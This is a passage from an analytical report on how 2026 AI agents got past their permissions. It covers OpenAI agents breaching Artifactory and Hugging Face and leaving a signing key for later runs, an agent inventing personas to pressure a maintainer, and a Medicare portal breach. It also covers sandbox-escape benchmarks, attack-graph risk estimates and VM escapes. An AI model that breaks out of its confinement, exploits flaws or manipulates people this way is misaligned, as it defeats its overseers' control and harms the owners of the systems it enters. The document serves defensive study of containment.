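The first command ran at 16:07 UTC on 11 July, and agents eventually ran code on 41 production workers. In less than 13 hours, they went from one worker to administrative control and control of host machines across several clusters. A cluster is a group of computers that one system manages together, so its administrator can start programs on any of them.

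In those hours, the agents extended their access mainly by using credentials. One worker held a token that could read a stored secret belonging to the tool Hugging Face uses to manage access to its clusters. With that secret, an agent listed about 54 destinations and could view a cluster as an administrator, but could not yet change anything. Other agents used access from the workers to create new containers in two connected clusters, one of them with access to the host machine's files. They also found a key for Hugging Face's private network, used it to connect a machine from outside, and downloaded four private code repositories.

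Some permissions did hold. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent repeated the attack on a different worker and obtained that machine's temporary credentials, which let it read information about the machine. When the agent tried to list more of the cluster and read the cluster's stored secrets, the cluster denied the requests.

None of this improved the agents' test scores. METR found that within hours of meeting on the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct secret strings. They believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the strings, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check.

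### OpenAI's own research cluster

The only clear case of agents exploiting a known but unpatched flaw occurred inside OpenAI on 19 July and was not part of the route to Hugging Face. Agents noticed that the machine hosting one of Artifactory's containers ran a version of the Linux kernel with a publicly disclosed flaw. They obtained an existing exploit and adapted it to the machine. Because a container shares its host's kernel, the exploit gave them root access to the host.

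From there, the agents became administrators of the whole cluster and read 956 secrets from the store where OpenAI kept passwords and keys, including some that belonged to its security monitoring tool. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the kernel flaw as recently disclosed, so OpenAI may have been only a little late with the patch. How long an owner can safely wait to patch depends on how fast agents can turn a public flaw into a working exploit, and these agents did it during an evaluation.

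On the same day, a different internal model became an administrator of Artifactory without any new exploit. It found the stolen signing key and code for forging logins in a part of Artifactory's storage that anyone could read without logging in. Agents in an earlier run had left both there. The earlier breach gave the same access but began with an unknown flaw. Patching that flaw would not have stopped the second model while the key remained valid.

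In one attack inside OpenAI, beginning on 9 July, an agent used another unknown flaw in Artifactory to store its own software image under the name of a trusted one. Any test machine that later fetched the trusted image could have received the agent's version. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any machine had run the image. An estimate of the agent's reachable set should still include this attack, since it gained the agent nothing only because no machine happened to fetch the image in time.

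### What flawless software would have prevented

Even if every program involved had enforced its own rules exactly, the agents would still have had their message board in Artifactory. The shared login would still have worked for every agent that had it, and the 14 Hugging Face credentials would still have been public.

But without the unknown flaws, agents that had no web access would have stayed off the internet, because all their known routes through Artifactory relied on a flaw. They could not have used the leaked credentials, and the July intrusion would not have happened in this form. By this test, the intrusion required unknown flaws, and the credentials determined how far it spread.

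Even flawless software would not have stopped some agents that already had web access from using other people's accounts. In May, OpenAI gave some agents in training access to web pages through a centrally controlled service. On 26 May, agents using this service found six exposed Hugging Face credentials and used them to create a repository and a small relay program on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI describes no flaw in that episode and has no evidence that it was connected to the July intrusion.

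The intrusion strongly supports two premises of the argument about permissions. OpenAI's account includes at least six previously unknown flaws, so some agents clearly can find and use them. Four of the six were in Artifactory, the service that agents had to contact to install packages. Permission to contact it looked minor, but it led to internet access, an administrator's role and a place to coordinate.

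The intrusion is weaker evidence about how often an ordinary agent would break access controls, because OpenAI had asked these agents to hack, removed the usual filters and given some of them far more computing effort than its customers can buy. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents, so outsiders can't judge how the instructions contributed.

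### Tests in which the agents already had access

Other incidents from 2026 made similar headlines but involved different boundaries. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

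AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools. It kept them in virtual machines and reports that none tried to break out or attack its systems. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project, then invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

Anyone with an account on such a site may propose a change or write to a maintainer, so most of the 19 actions seem to be permitted functions used in unintended ways. GitHub, which hosted the project, did confirm that some of them broke its terms of service. The incident is good evidence that the set of actions granted to an agent can allow serious harm. It does not show that an agent can get past the control that confines it, because the control was set to let the agent out.

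AISI also found that faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its limits. Hard or impossible tasks preceded the misbehaviour at OpenAI too. But agents at AISI sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended, so such tasks don't explain all of the misbehaviour there.

In two further incidents, both tied to the testing firm Irregular, a misconfiguration gave the agents their access. In one, the Anthropic models that Cohen and colleagues describe entered the systems of three organisations during security tests. In the other, according to NDTV Profit's *'Utterly Unacceptable'*, a Meta model hacked into another company during a security test after a setup error gave it unintended internet access.

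A setup error doesn't fit any of the four kinds. The control enforced its settings correctly, but the settings were wrong. Settings are part of the trusted computing base, so the owner's intended limit still failed, and it would have failed with a much less skilled agent. Neither incident is evidence that a model can break out of a correctly configured test environment. The models' later actions may support the argument, because they got into systems without the owners' authorisation, but that depends on whether they used a flaw or an exposed password.

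### The Medicare portal

The breach of an Australian government website in June 2026 is harder to classify because the published accounts conflict. OpenAI had asked an experimental model to research how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in part of Victoria. The task did not involve hacking. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service early on 19 June and retrieved public and non-public data.

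The agent may not have hacked anything. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined archived copies of the site's code, which showed that the site itself sent visitors to a guest entrance that required no password. The internal file names the agent saw might have been in the site's published code, and the files it allegedly wrote might have been charts that the site generated automatically. If so, the supposed breach was ordinary use of a badly configured website.

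An automatic chart does not account for what OpenAI itself described. In a 10 September email to the agency that runs the portal, OpenAI said the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface. The model had also created a small test file on the server and read it back. The agency's security team confirmed on 15 September that a vulnerability existed, but the public learned this only when the government released the documents in November.

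OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, three days after Martin's article, acknowledged that the company's models had accessed Australian government websites in unauthorised ways. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces the details: the model ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files. The earlier email had reported no evidence that the model accessed credentials, so OpenAI evidently took a more serious view of the breach as it investigated.

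The two accounts can both be largely right. The agent could have contacted the server without a password through the guest entrance, then used a flaw to make it run commands. The breach is therefore best classed as an exploited flaw in a service open to the public. Neither OpenAI nor the agency has disclosed whether the software's maker already knew of the flaw, so it could be a zero-day or a known but unpatched flaw.

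This makes the Medicare breach a better test of the argument than AISI's incident. In one respect it is also a better test than the Hugging Face intrusion, because the agent was doing ordinary research. There may have been other such cases. Martin also reports that Transluce, a non-profit research lab, linked OpenAI's agents to attack techniques used against several other websites in May and June, during routine searches for data.

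OpenAI's review of its agents' activity on other Australian sites found a mixture of causes. In Victoria, agents used an exposed access key to query a health reporting system. In New South Wales, a public crime-mapping tool supplied the credentials that an agent used to request technical information about the site. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’* also reports that a model sent specially constructed queries to a fire-history service and inferred details of its database that were not meant to be public.

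The agents tried and failed to get past access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and the data they downloaded appears to have been public. Information Age reports that the agent behind the Medicare breach had tried the Institute first. It was not authorised to see non-public data at either site, but only the Medicare portal had a flaw it could use.

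## Estimating what an agent could reach beyond its permissions

An agent's permissions aren't enough to predict which systems it could break into. To estimate this, its owner can map the routes from the agent to whatever needs protection, find out how good the agent is at exploiting flaws, and combine the answers into a rough probability that the agent could reach it. The probability won't be accurate, but it helps to show which changes would lower the risk and which would hardly affect it.

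### Mapping the routes

The map begins with every service the agent may contact. For each one, the owner notes which other systems the service can contact, what privileges it has, and which credentials it stores or shares. The owner then does the same for those other systems, and continues until no new ones turn up. Part of the map for the company's coding agent might look like this:

| What the agent can contact | Where that leads | Credentials on the route |
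|---|---|---|
| Package server | The internet | One login, shared by all agents |
| Source code | Any system whose password is in the files | Passwords left there by mistake |
| The server's kernel | Everything on the server, including the payroll file | None needed by whoever controls the kernel |

The kernel belongs on the map even though it isn't listed in any permission, because every program on the server sends requests to it. The shared login needs its own entry because anything one agent does with it, such as leaving a file, can affect all the other agents.

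Security researchers draw such maps as *attack graphs*, which link exploits to conditions such as "the agent can contact the package server". Each exploit has arrows coming in from the conditions it needs and arrows going out to the new conditions it creates. A route is a series of exploits, each of which needs only conditions that held at the start or that earlier exploits created. A password the agent already has is a starting condition, so it doesn't lengthen the route.

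### Counting unknown flaws

An attack graph of known flaws has an obvious gap. If the company has patched them all, the graph contains no routes, although the agent might still find a zero-day. Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2013), in *k-Zero Day Safety*, fill this gap by assuming that any service open to the network, and any control that restricts access to one, may have a flaw that nobody knows about. They don't try to estimate how likely each flaw is. They count how many different unknown flaws an attacker would need to reach a particular asset by the easiest route:

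k(a) = min { d(r) : r is a route to a }

Here *a* is the asset and d(r) is the number of different unknown flaws that route *r* requires.

In their example, an outsider wants full control of host 2, a computer on an internal network. A firewall blocks outside connections to host 2 but allows them to its neighbour, host 1, which can contact host 2. Host 1 runs a web server, and both hosts run the same remote login program. The outsider could exploit one flaw in the web server and then another in the login program on host 2. Getting past the firewall and then exploiting the login program also takes two flaws. But the outsider could also use a single flaw in the login program to take over host 1 and then host 2, so *k* is 1.

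If host 1 accepts logins only from certain addresses, the outsider must defeat that restriction too, and *k* rises to 2. A vulnerability scanner would rate the two arrangements the same, because neither has a known flaw.

The same method applies to the coding agent. Suppose it may contact only a package server, which downloads packages from the internet. The agent can reach the internet by exploiting one flaw that lets it choose the requests the server sends, so *k* is 1. OpenAI's package service had this flaw in July.

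Suppose the company instead gives the agent an offline copy of the packages. A separate import machine downloads them and passes them to the copy. By this route, the agent would need a flaw in the copy and then a flaw in the import machine, which raises the count to 2. If both machines run the same software, one flaw might defeat both, which would bring the count back to 1.

The offline copy also achieves little unless the company removes any connection from the agent's network to the internet through a firewall, since a flaw in the firewall would otherwise be enough. Wang, Jajodia and colleagues point out that none of the usual security improvements is certain to raise *k*, because improving one route does nothing about an easier one. Credentials can also lower *k*. If someone has left the import machine's password in the source code, the agent needs only the flaw in the copy. If the agent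 can log in directly to a machine with internet access, *k* is 0.

Finding the exact value of *k* is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large network. Checking whether *k* is at least some small number, such as 2 or 3, is much easier and is usually all an owner needs. Getting the map itself right is harder. In *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues list the assumption of a complete attack graph as one of the method's limitations.

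A high count is reassuring only if attackers rarely have several unknown flaws at once. This was a reasonable assumption in 2013, but OpenAI's agents had several. The count is still useful for ranking designs, but a count of 2 offers less protection against such agents than it once did, and how much less depends on the agent's skill.

### How well agents exploit a single flaw

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) presents SandboxEscapeBench, the most relevant published test for an agent in a container. It puts the agent in a container inside a virtual machine and stores a secret string in the virtual machine's files. An agent that gets out of the container can read the string but is still inside the virtual machine, so the test does not endanger the computer running the virtual machine.

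Of the 18 scenarios, four involve the software that manages groups of containers, eight involve the software that starts and configures a container, and six involve the kernel. The researchers gave each scenario a known weakness, ranging from a careless setting to a kernel flaw with a published exploit. They told the agent to escape but didn't tell it what the weakness was.

In the first round, each attempt had a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each escaped in about half of their attempts, but never at the two hardest of the five difficulty levels. Many attempts cost around a dollar. The researchers soon had to update the paper because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, given up to 100 million tokens per attempt, escaped at least once in every scenario.

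Mythos Preview still failed 14 times. Each time, the sandbox had stopped responding after the agent's attempts to break out. The researchers count a crash as a failure because in real use it would alert someone and stop the agent, but a crash is weak evidence that the container would have held.

These scores measure how often an agent escapes when there is a way out, not how often a patched and carefully configured container has one. The test also leaves out flaws in the hypervisor. During its development, models found four ways out that the researchers had not intended, two of which used default login credentials. Specialists building a sandbox to test escapes overlooked these routes, so most owners' maps probably have gaps too.

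*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark that OpenAI's agents were working on in July. The benchmark tests only whether an agent can exploit known flaws, of which 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in Chrome's JavaScript engine and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and then has two hours to run code it should not be able to run.

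With some standard protections switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120. When the researchers repeated those successful tasks with the protections on, Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21. The protections stopped most of the exploits, but an owner with many agents could not count on them to stop every one.

The official scores also omit successes that matter to an owner. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret string in another 69 tasks, and GPT-5.5 in another 90, without using the flaw they had been given. In most cases, the agent had noticed a more useful flaw nearby. In a few, it decided that the given flaw was unusable and searched the program for a new one. These results don't count because the benchmark measures skill with a particular flaw, but an agent trying to get past an access control can use any flaw it finds.

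The scores are lower bounds for other reasons too. Each agent had one attempt per task, and when the researchers gave Mythos Preview six hours instead of two, it was still solving new tasks near the end. Different models solved different tasks, and all the runs together solved 239. Some models also refused tasks or gave up early, so a low score can reflect this behavior rather than a lack of skill. A perfect score was not possible either. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports the benchmark creators' estimate that only 60–70% of the flaws can be exploited in this way even with the protections off.

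Newer models score higher on ExploitGym. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model of that name, released in September 2026, reached 42.4% in OpenAI's own tests. Mythos Preview's 157 tasks amount to 17.5%, but the two figures may come from different setups, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Tests that use old flaws can overstate how well an agent would exploit a flaw that nobody has written about. The same article reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of known browser flaws, but only 39% on a version rebuilt with recent ones, probably because the model had learned about the older flaws in training.

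### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An agent that faces an unfamiliar control must find a flaw before exploiting it, and the evidence about finding flaws is less clear. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

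Epoch AI had to rely on indirect evidence of how well AI finds flaws. Twenty-one organisations, including users of Mythos Preview, reported 142% more serious flaws in April 2026 than their 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to help secure important software, so the increase may partly reflect people searching more. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, used Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Earlier AI tools may already have found most of curl's flaws.

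Software that many people have searched for flaws with good tools probably has fewer left for an agent to find, while a company's own internal programs, which hardly anyone has searched, may have many.

Tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest that finding new flaws is no longer unusual. OpenAI states that, with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, although it did not succeed against Irregular's fully hardened targets.

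### How well agents attack a whole network

Routes on a real map often have several stages, and an agent can be good at each kind of stage but bad at connecting them. AISI tests this with *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks that an agent must work through. In one, The Last Ones, the agent has to complete 32 steps, from exploring a small company's network to taking it over, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, and it did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

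Anthropic then gave AISI a newer version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* A supplier's update can therefore expand what an agent can reach even if the model's name stays the same.

Both networks were easy targets because they had no defenders and AISI had planted weaknesses in them. AISI spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, which has no planted attack route. It represents a company that does sensitive research. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, automatic security software on its computers and a separate workstation for administrators. The agent starts with a network connection but no credentials for the company's systems, and must gain administrator access to the research systems.

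AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the July intrusion, never did. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the model's median run at 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168.

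This is the best published evidence that an agent can find its own route through a network even when the designers tried not to leave one. Most of its limits made the task easier than a real attack. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. It had also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because that protection did not work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router let the agents contact internal services that they should have been able to reach only after breaking into other machines.

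The router also shows how a map can have gaps. AISI had help from a security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design, but the network still had an easier way in than intended.

The result may also understate the risk. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's view that it is "a floor, not a ceiling". Better tools, a larger budget or human guidance might improve the models' performance. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. But the NCSC also says the test provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, which is little reassurance to an owner without one.

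The owner's conclusions from these tests will soon be out of date. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than that trend predicted.

### Combining the estimates

A simple formula brings the map and the measurements together:

chance of breach = q × (1 − (1 − w × p)ⁿ)

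- *q* is the chance that there is a route the agent could use
- *w* is the chance that a given run of the agent tries to get past its permissions
- *p* is the chance that such a try succeeds, if there is a route
- *n* is the number of runs

If there is a usable route, each run has a chance *w* × *p* of causing a breach. The chance that none of the *n* runs causes one is (1 − *w* × *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *w* × *p*)ⁿ. The factor *q* accounts for the possibility that there is no usable route.

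Suppose there is a 30% chance of a usable route, every run tries, one try in 200 succeeds, and the company runs the agent 1,000 times. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how differently the four factors behave:

| | q | w | p | n | Chance of breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.3 | 1 | 0.005 | 1,000 | 30% |
| Half the success rate | 0.3 | 1 | 0.0025 | 1,000 | 28% |
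| Half the chance of a route | 0.15 | 1 | 0.005 | 1,000 | 15% |
| A tenth of the runs | 0.3 | 1 | 0.005 | 100 | 12% |
| A hundredth of the tries | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 1,000 | 1.5% |

With the starting values, the agents are almost certain to get through if a route exists, since 1,000 tries at one in 200 would produce five successes on average. Halving each try's chance of success still leaves an average of 2.5 successes, so the risk hardly changes. Halving *q* halves the risk, because it removes the route in half of the cases where there was one.

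Reducing *w* or *p* greatly lowers the chance of a breach only if it makes *n* × *w* × *p* much smaller than 1. The chance is then roughly *q* × *n* × *w* × *p*, so halving any of the four factors halves it. Cutting *p* a hundredfold has the same effect as cutting *w* a hundredfold, because the formula uses only their product.

#### Choosing the numbers

The map helps estimate *q*, though a count of flaws is not a probability. If the agent can contact ten services, and each independently has a 3% chance of containing a flaw that is enough by itself, then *q* is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. For a large, complicated service like the one at OpenAI, 3% is far too low. Agents found four previously unknown flaws in that program within a few months, so a cautious owner would set *q* close to 1. The chance of a breach is then about 99% if the other starting values stay the same.

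The success rate *p* depends on how much effort the agent can put into a run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 attempts at Zero Energy, but it worked on nothing else for hours. A coding agent that meets a refusal while fixing a test might spend only a few minutes looking for a way around it. Limits on time and tokens therefore reduce *p*, although Marchand and colleagues warn that failing to find an exploit within a given budget does not rule one out.

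An owner can also measure *p* directly by telling the agent to break out of a copy of the real system, but this takes many runs. If the agent fails 300 times in a row, the owner can be 95% confident only that *p* is below about 1%. If *p* were 1%, a company that ran the agent 1,000 times would almost certainly have a breach, provided that a route existed and the agent tried to break out on every run.

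Estimates of *w* are the least stable. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. But in AISI's own simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The rate evidently depends on the situation, so a figure from one test may poorly predict how an agent behaves when doing different work.

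Even if an agent never tries to break out in 100 test runs, *w* could be as high as 3%. With the other starting values, that would mean a 4% chance of a breach.

### When one run affects another

The formula assumes that, if a route exists, the runs are independent. This is rarely true of runs by copies of the same model, so the result can be too high or too low.

Copies of a model share the same weaknesses. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 10% chance that the model can use the route in one try out of 20, and a 90% chance that it can't use it. The average success rate is still 0.005, but the chance of a breach after 1,000 runs is only about 3%, not 30%, because there is a 90% chance that every copy fails. An owner who is unsure about a model's ability should therefore calculate the risk for each possibility and average the results, weighted by likelihood, rather than put an average *p*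 into the formula.

Shared discoveries have the opposite effect. Suppose a route needs two different flaws, and each run has a 0.5% chance of finding each of them. A run working alone must find both, and its chance of doing so is 0.005², or one in 40,000. Over 1,000 runs, with *q* at 0.3, the chance of a breach is about 0.7%. If the agents can share what they find, one run can find the first flaw and another the second. The chance of a breach is then about 30%, so requiring a second flaw provides almost no protection.

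This example assumes that every agent can exploit a flaw another agent describes, which is not always true. When Marchand and colleagues told agents which weakness a container had, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about twice as often on hard tasks, but GPT-5 with larger token budgets did little better than it had without being told.

Agents can share discoveries without running at the same time, as happened with the signing key left behind in OpenAI's package service. To keep its runs close to independent, a company would have to give each agent its own login, erase whatever a run leaves behind, and check every shared service for places where one agent can leave something that another can read.

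## Isolating the agent with virtual machines and separate hardware

The most direct way to lower the chance of a breach is to remove the routes an agent could use, because a flaw helps the agent only if it can send something to the flawed program. An owner can't remove every flaw from an operating system, but can limit the agent to contacting a few small programs. The fewer programs the agent can contact, the less its hacking skill adds to its reachable set, and on a computer with no connections, an expert hacker can reach little more than a beginner.

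Isolation is a strong answer to the argument about permissions because it doesn't rely on the agent behaving well or on predicting how skilled the next model will be. How well it works depends on how much software remains at the boundary and how much access to the outside world the agent needs for its work.

### From a container to a disconnected computer

Each arrangement in this table leaves the agent less to attack than the one above it.

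| Arrangement | What the agent's code shares with other software | What it can still attack | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel | The kernel and the container software | Very little |
| Filtered container | The host's kernel, behind a filter | The filter and whatever it lets through | Some programs run slowly or not at all |
| Ordinary virtual machine | The hypervisor, simulated devices and physical hardware | All of these, and the parts of the host's kernel that support them | Memory and start-up time |
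| Small virtual machine | The same, with far fewer simulated devices | The same, but much less code | No display or other extras |
| Dedicated computer | The network | Network services and remote management tools | One machine for each agent |
| One-way link | A connection that carries data in one direction | Whatever receives the agent's data, if the link points outwards | No replies, so most online services don't work |
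| Full disconnection | Nothing except what people carry in and out | The people, and the programs that open its results | No online services, including hosted models |

Plain containers are popular because they are fast and nearly all software works in them. Marchand and colleagues cite a survey of more than 200 weaknesses in containers and the layers beneath them, and advise developers not to rely on Docker, the best-known container tool, alone. They also cite the NCSC's advice that a hypervisor is the bare minimum, with a container inside it to remove unneeded privileges. But *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a sandbox for Macs, reports anecdotal evidence that most users of coding agents run them without a sandbox.

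A filtered container puts a layer between the agent's code and the host's kernel. Anthropic's chat service runs code in gVisor, a program that handles most kernel requests itself and passes on only a few. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* also describes a lighter filter for Claude Code, which runs on the user's own computer. The operating system lets the agent write only inside the project folder and blocks the network by default. Before this filter was added, Claude Code asked for permission before each risky action. Users approved about 93% of the requests and gave them less attention as they piled up. The filter cut permission requests by 84%.

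To escape from a virtual machine, an agent must get past the hypervisor or the simulated disk, screen and network card that the host provides. Small virtual machines, such as those made with the program Firecracker, leave out most of these devices. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of AI coding, reports that their speed is close to that of containers. The cloud company Vercel (2026) gives each sandbox its own Firecracker virtual machine and assumes that the code inside already controls that machine's kernel. Vercel's chief technology officer ran an open-weight model, which anyone can download, without safeguards and had it attack the sandbox. The model studied the kernel and built tools to search for flaws, but did not escape.

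Virtual machines have drawbacks besides slower speed. When Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, ran entirely inside one, any failure at start-up left the user with no agent to ask for help. Companies also asked why their security software, which runs on the host, could not monitor the agent's activity.

A dedicated computer removes the shared processor, memory and hypervisor, but its network connection is as dangerous as before. OpenAI's agents reached the internet in July through the package service, and they could have done the same from separate computers.

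A one-way link, often called a data diode, has hardware that can only send at one end and hardware that can only receive at the other. A link that points towards the agent lets packages and data in but nothing out. The agent can't send the request that starts a normal download, so someone outside must choose the files and send them in. A link can also point away from the agent to deliver its results. The agent then can't see how the receiving computer responds, which makes it much harder to attack that computer in stages.

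A fully disconnected computer can't use hosted models, because these run on their supplier's servers. The owner can instead run an open-weight model on that computer, or disconnect only the sandbox where the agent's code runs. In the second case, software outside the sandbox calls the model, passes each command into the sandbox and returns the result as text. The isolation then also depends on that software and any other tools it lets the model use.

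### Tests of virtual machines

The best public evidence about ordinary virtual machines comes from an August 2026 test by the security company Trail of Bits. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* describes how a researcher told GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model, to escape a virtual machine and read a secret file. The host was the researcher's own Linux computer, which ran an older version of Debian that still gets security updates. After each success, the researcher made the task harder.

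| What the agent faced | Result | Flaws it used |
|---|---|---|
| The computer as it was | Host crashed after about an hour | A recently disclosed flaw in the host's kernel |
| The same, with the kernel updated | Escape | Two known flaws in a networking library, one of which nobody had labelled as a security problem |
| The newest virtual machine software, with unneeded features removed | Escape | Three unknown flaws, and one that kernel developers had fixed but Debian had not |
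| Firecracker | Host crashed, no escape | Kernel flaws that developers had already fixed |

Trail of Bits counts three escapes, but only two happened. In the other case, the exploit crashed the host, and the researcher had no doubt that the agent would soon have corrected it. The later of the two escapes is more worrying because the agent found and combined three unknown flaws. It escaped even though *k*, the count of unknown flaws that Wang, Jajodia and colleagues proposed, could have been as high as 3 for this arrangement.

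The setup helped the agent in some ways. The agent ran on the host and logged in to the virtual machine, because the researcher expected the virtual machine to crash. It could therefore probably learn about the host's software more easily than an agent confined from the start. The researcher also restarted the computer whenever the agent crashed it, whereas in a company a crash might have led someone to investigate.

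Security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, wrote that this approach "won't work". The evidence supports his claim for a full-featured virtual machine on an ordinary computer, but not for every virtual machine. The same agent failed against Firecracker, although Trail of Bits thinks it might have succeeded with more time.

The details also suggest that removing features helps. The agent found a flaw in the code that draws a virtual machine's screen but could not use it, because this virtual machine had no display. One of the three unknown flaws was in a feature that only very old versions of Windows need. In a comment under Schneier's post, a reader quotes a maintainer of the software as saying the feature should be retired.

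#### The Claude Cowork escape

A virtual machine can also fail to contain an agent when its hypervisor works correctly. In July 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI showed that Claude Cowork could get out of its virtual machine on a user's Mac. The user had connected only one folder, but according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, the Mac shared its whole file system with the virtual machine, in a form that only an administrator inside the virtual machine could use. The researchers found that a kernel flaw let an ordinary user inside become an administrator. After one short message from them, the agent could read and change files all over the Mac, including login keys. They estimated that about 500,000 people had been exposed.

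In *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability*, Damore calls the flaw a zero-day but also reports that Linux developers had fixed it in mid-June, so it was already known by the July disclosure.

The mistake was to have the virtual machine's own kernel enforce the check on who could see the rest of the Mac, because anyone who controlled that kernel could change the check. This violates Anderson's condition that a reference monitor must be tamper-proof. Anthropic's own account of Cowork had already identified which isolation mechanisms would survive an agent's takeover of that kernel, and only two of the six main ones would.

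Anthropic closed the researchers' report without a direct fix, but later versions of Cowork run on Anthropic's servers by default. *Using Cowork safely* describes an environment that can't contact the user's home or company network and disappears when the session ends. The agent reaches local files through a separate program on the user's computer, which gives it access only to the folders the user has connected. This puts the agent and most of the user's files on different machines, but the separate program still needs to refuse access to everything else.

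### Data that leaves by an approved connection

Vercel enforces its network rules on the host, outside the virtual machine, which avoids Cowork's mistake. In October 2026, researchers at the security company AIR still found a way to get data out. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that a specially made digital certificate could make an approved server contact an unapproved one and pass data to it. The sandbox contacted only the approved server, so its traffic looked normal. AIR had found no sign that anyone had used the flaw. Vercel told AIR it needed time to work out a fix.

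People led the work at both AIR and Accomplish AI, so neither case measures how often an agent would find such a route on its own. Both cases show where such routes exist in products that companies already use.

An approved connection can leak data even when every component works as designed. Cowork's network filter had to allow traffic to Anthropic's own service, since the agent can't run without it. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file could give the agent an attacker's access key for that service, along with hidden instructions to upload the user's documents. The filter allowed the upload to the attacker's account because the destination was approved. Anthropic concluded that approving a destination gives the agent every function the destination offers, including those the owner didn't intend to allow.

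Descriptions of a sandbox's network access can also be wrong. Amazon originally promised "complete isolation with no external access" in one mode of its service for running agents' code, but Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the isolation was incomplete. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* lists several causes of such gaps, including an address lookup service that still works when all other network access is off, and an empty allowlist that the software treats as allowing all connections.

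### The confinement problem

Closing every ordinary connection may not stop information from getting out. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it can't pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson calls this the *confinement problem* and divides the possible leaks into three groups.

- *Storage channels* are places where the program can write and an outsider can later read, such as a temporary file.
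- *Legitimate channels* are outputs that the program is supposed to produce. A program that charges for its services could hide a few bits of information in the amount of the bill.
- *Covert channels* were never meant to carry information. A program could work the processor hard to send a 1 and rest to send a 0, while another program on the computer watches how fast everything runs.

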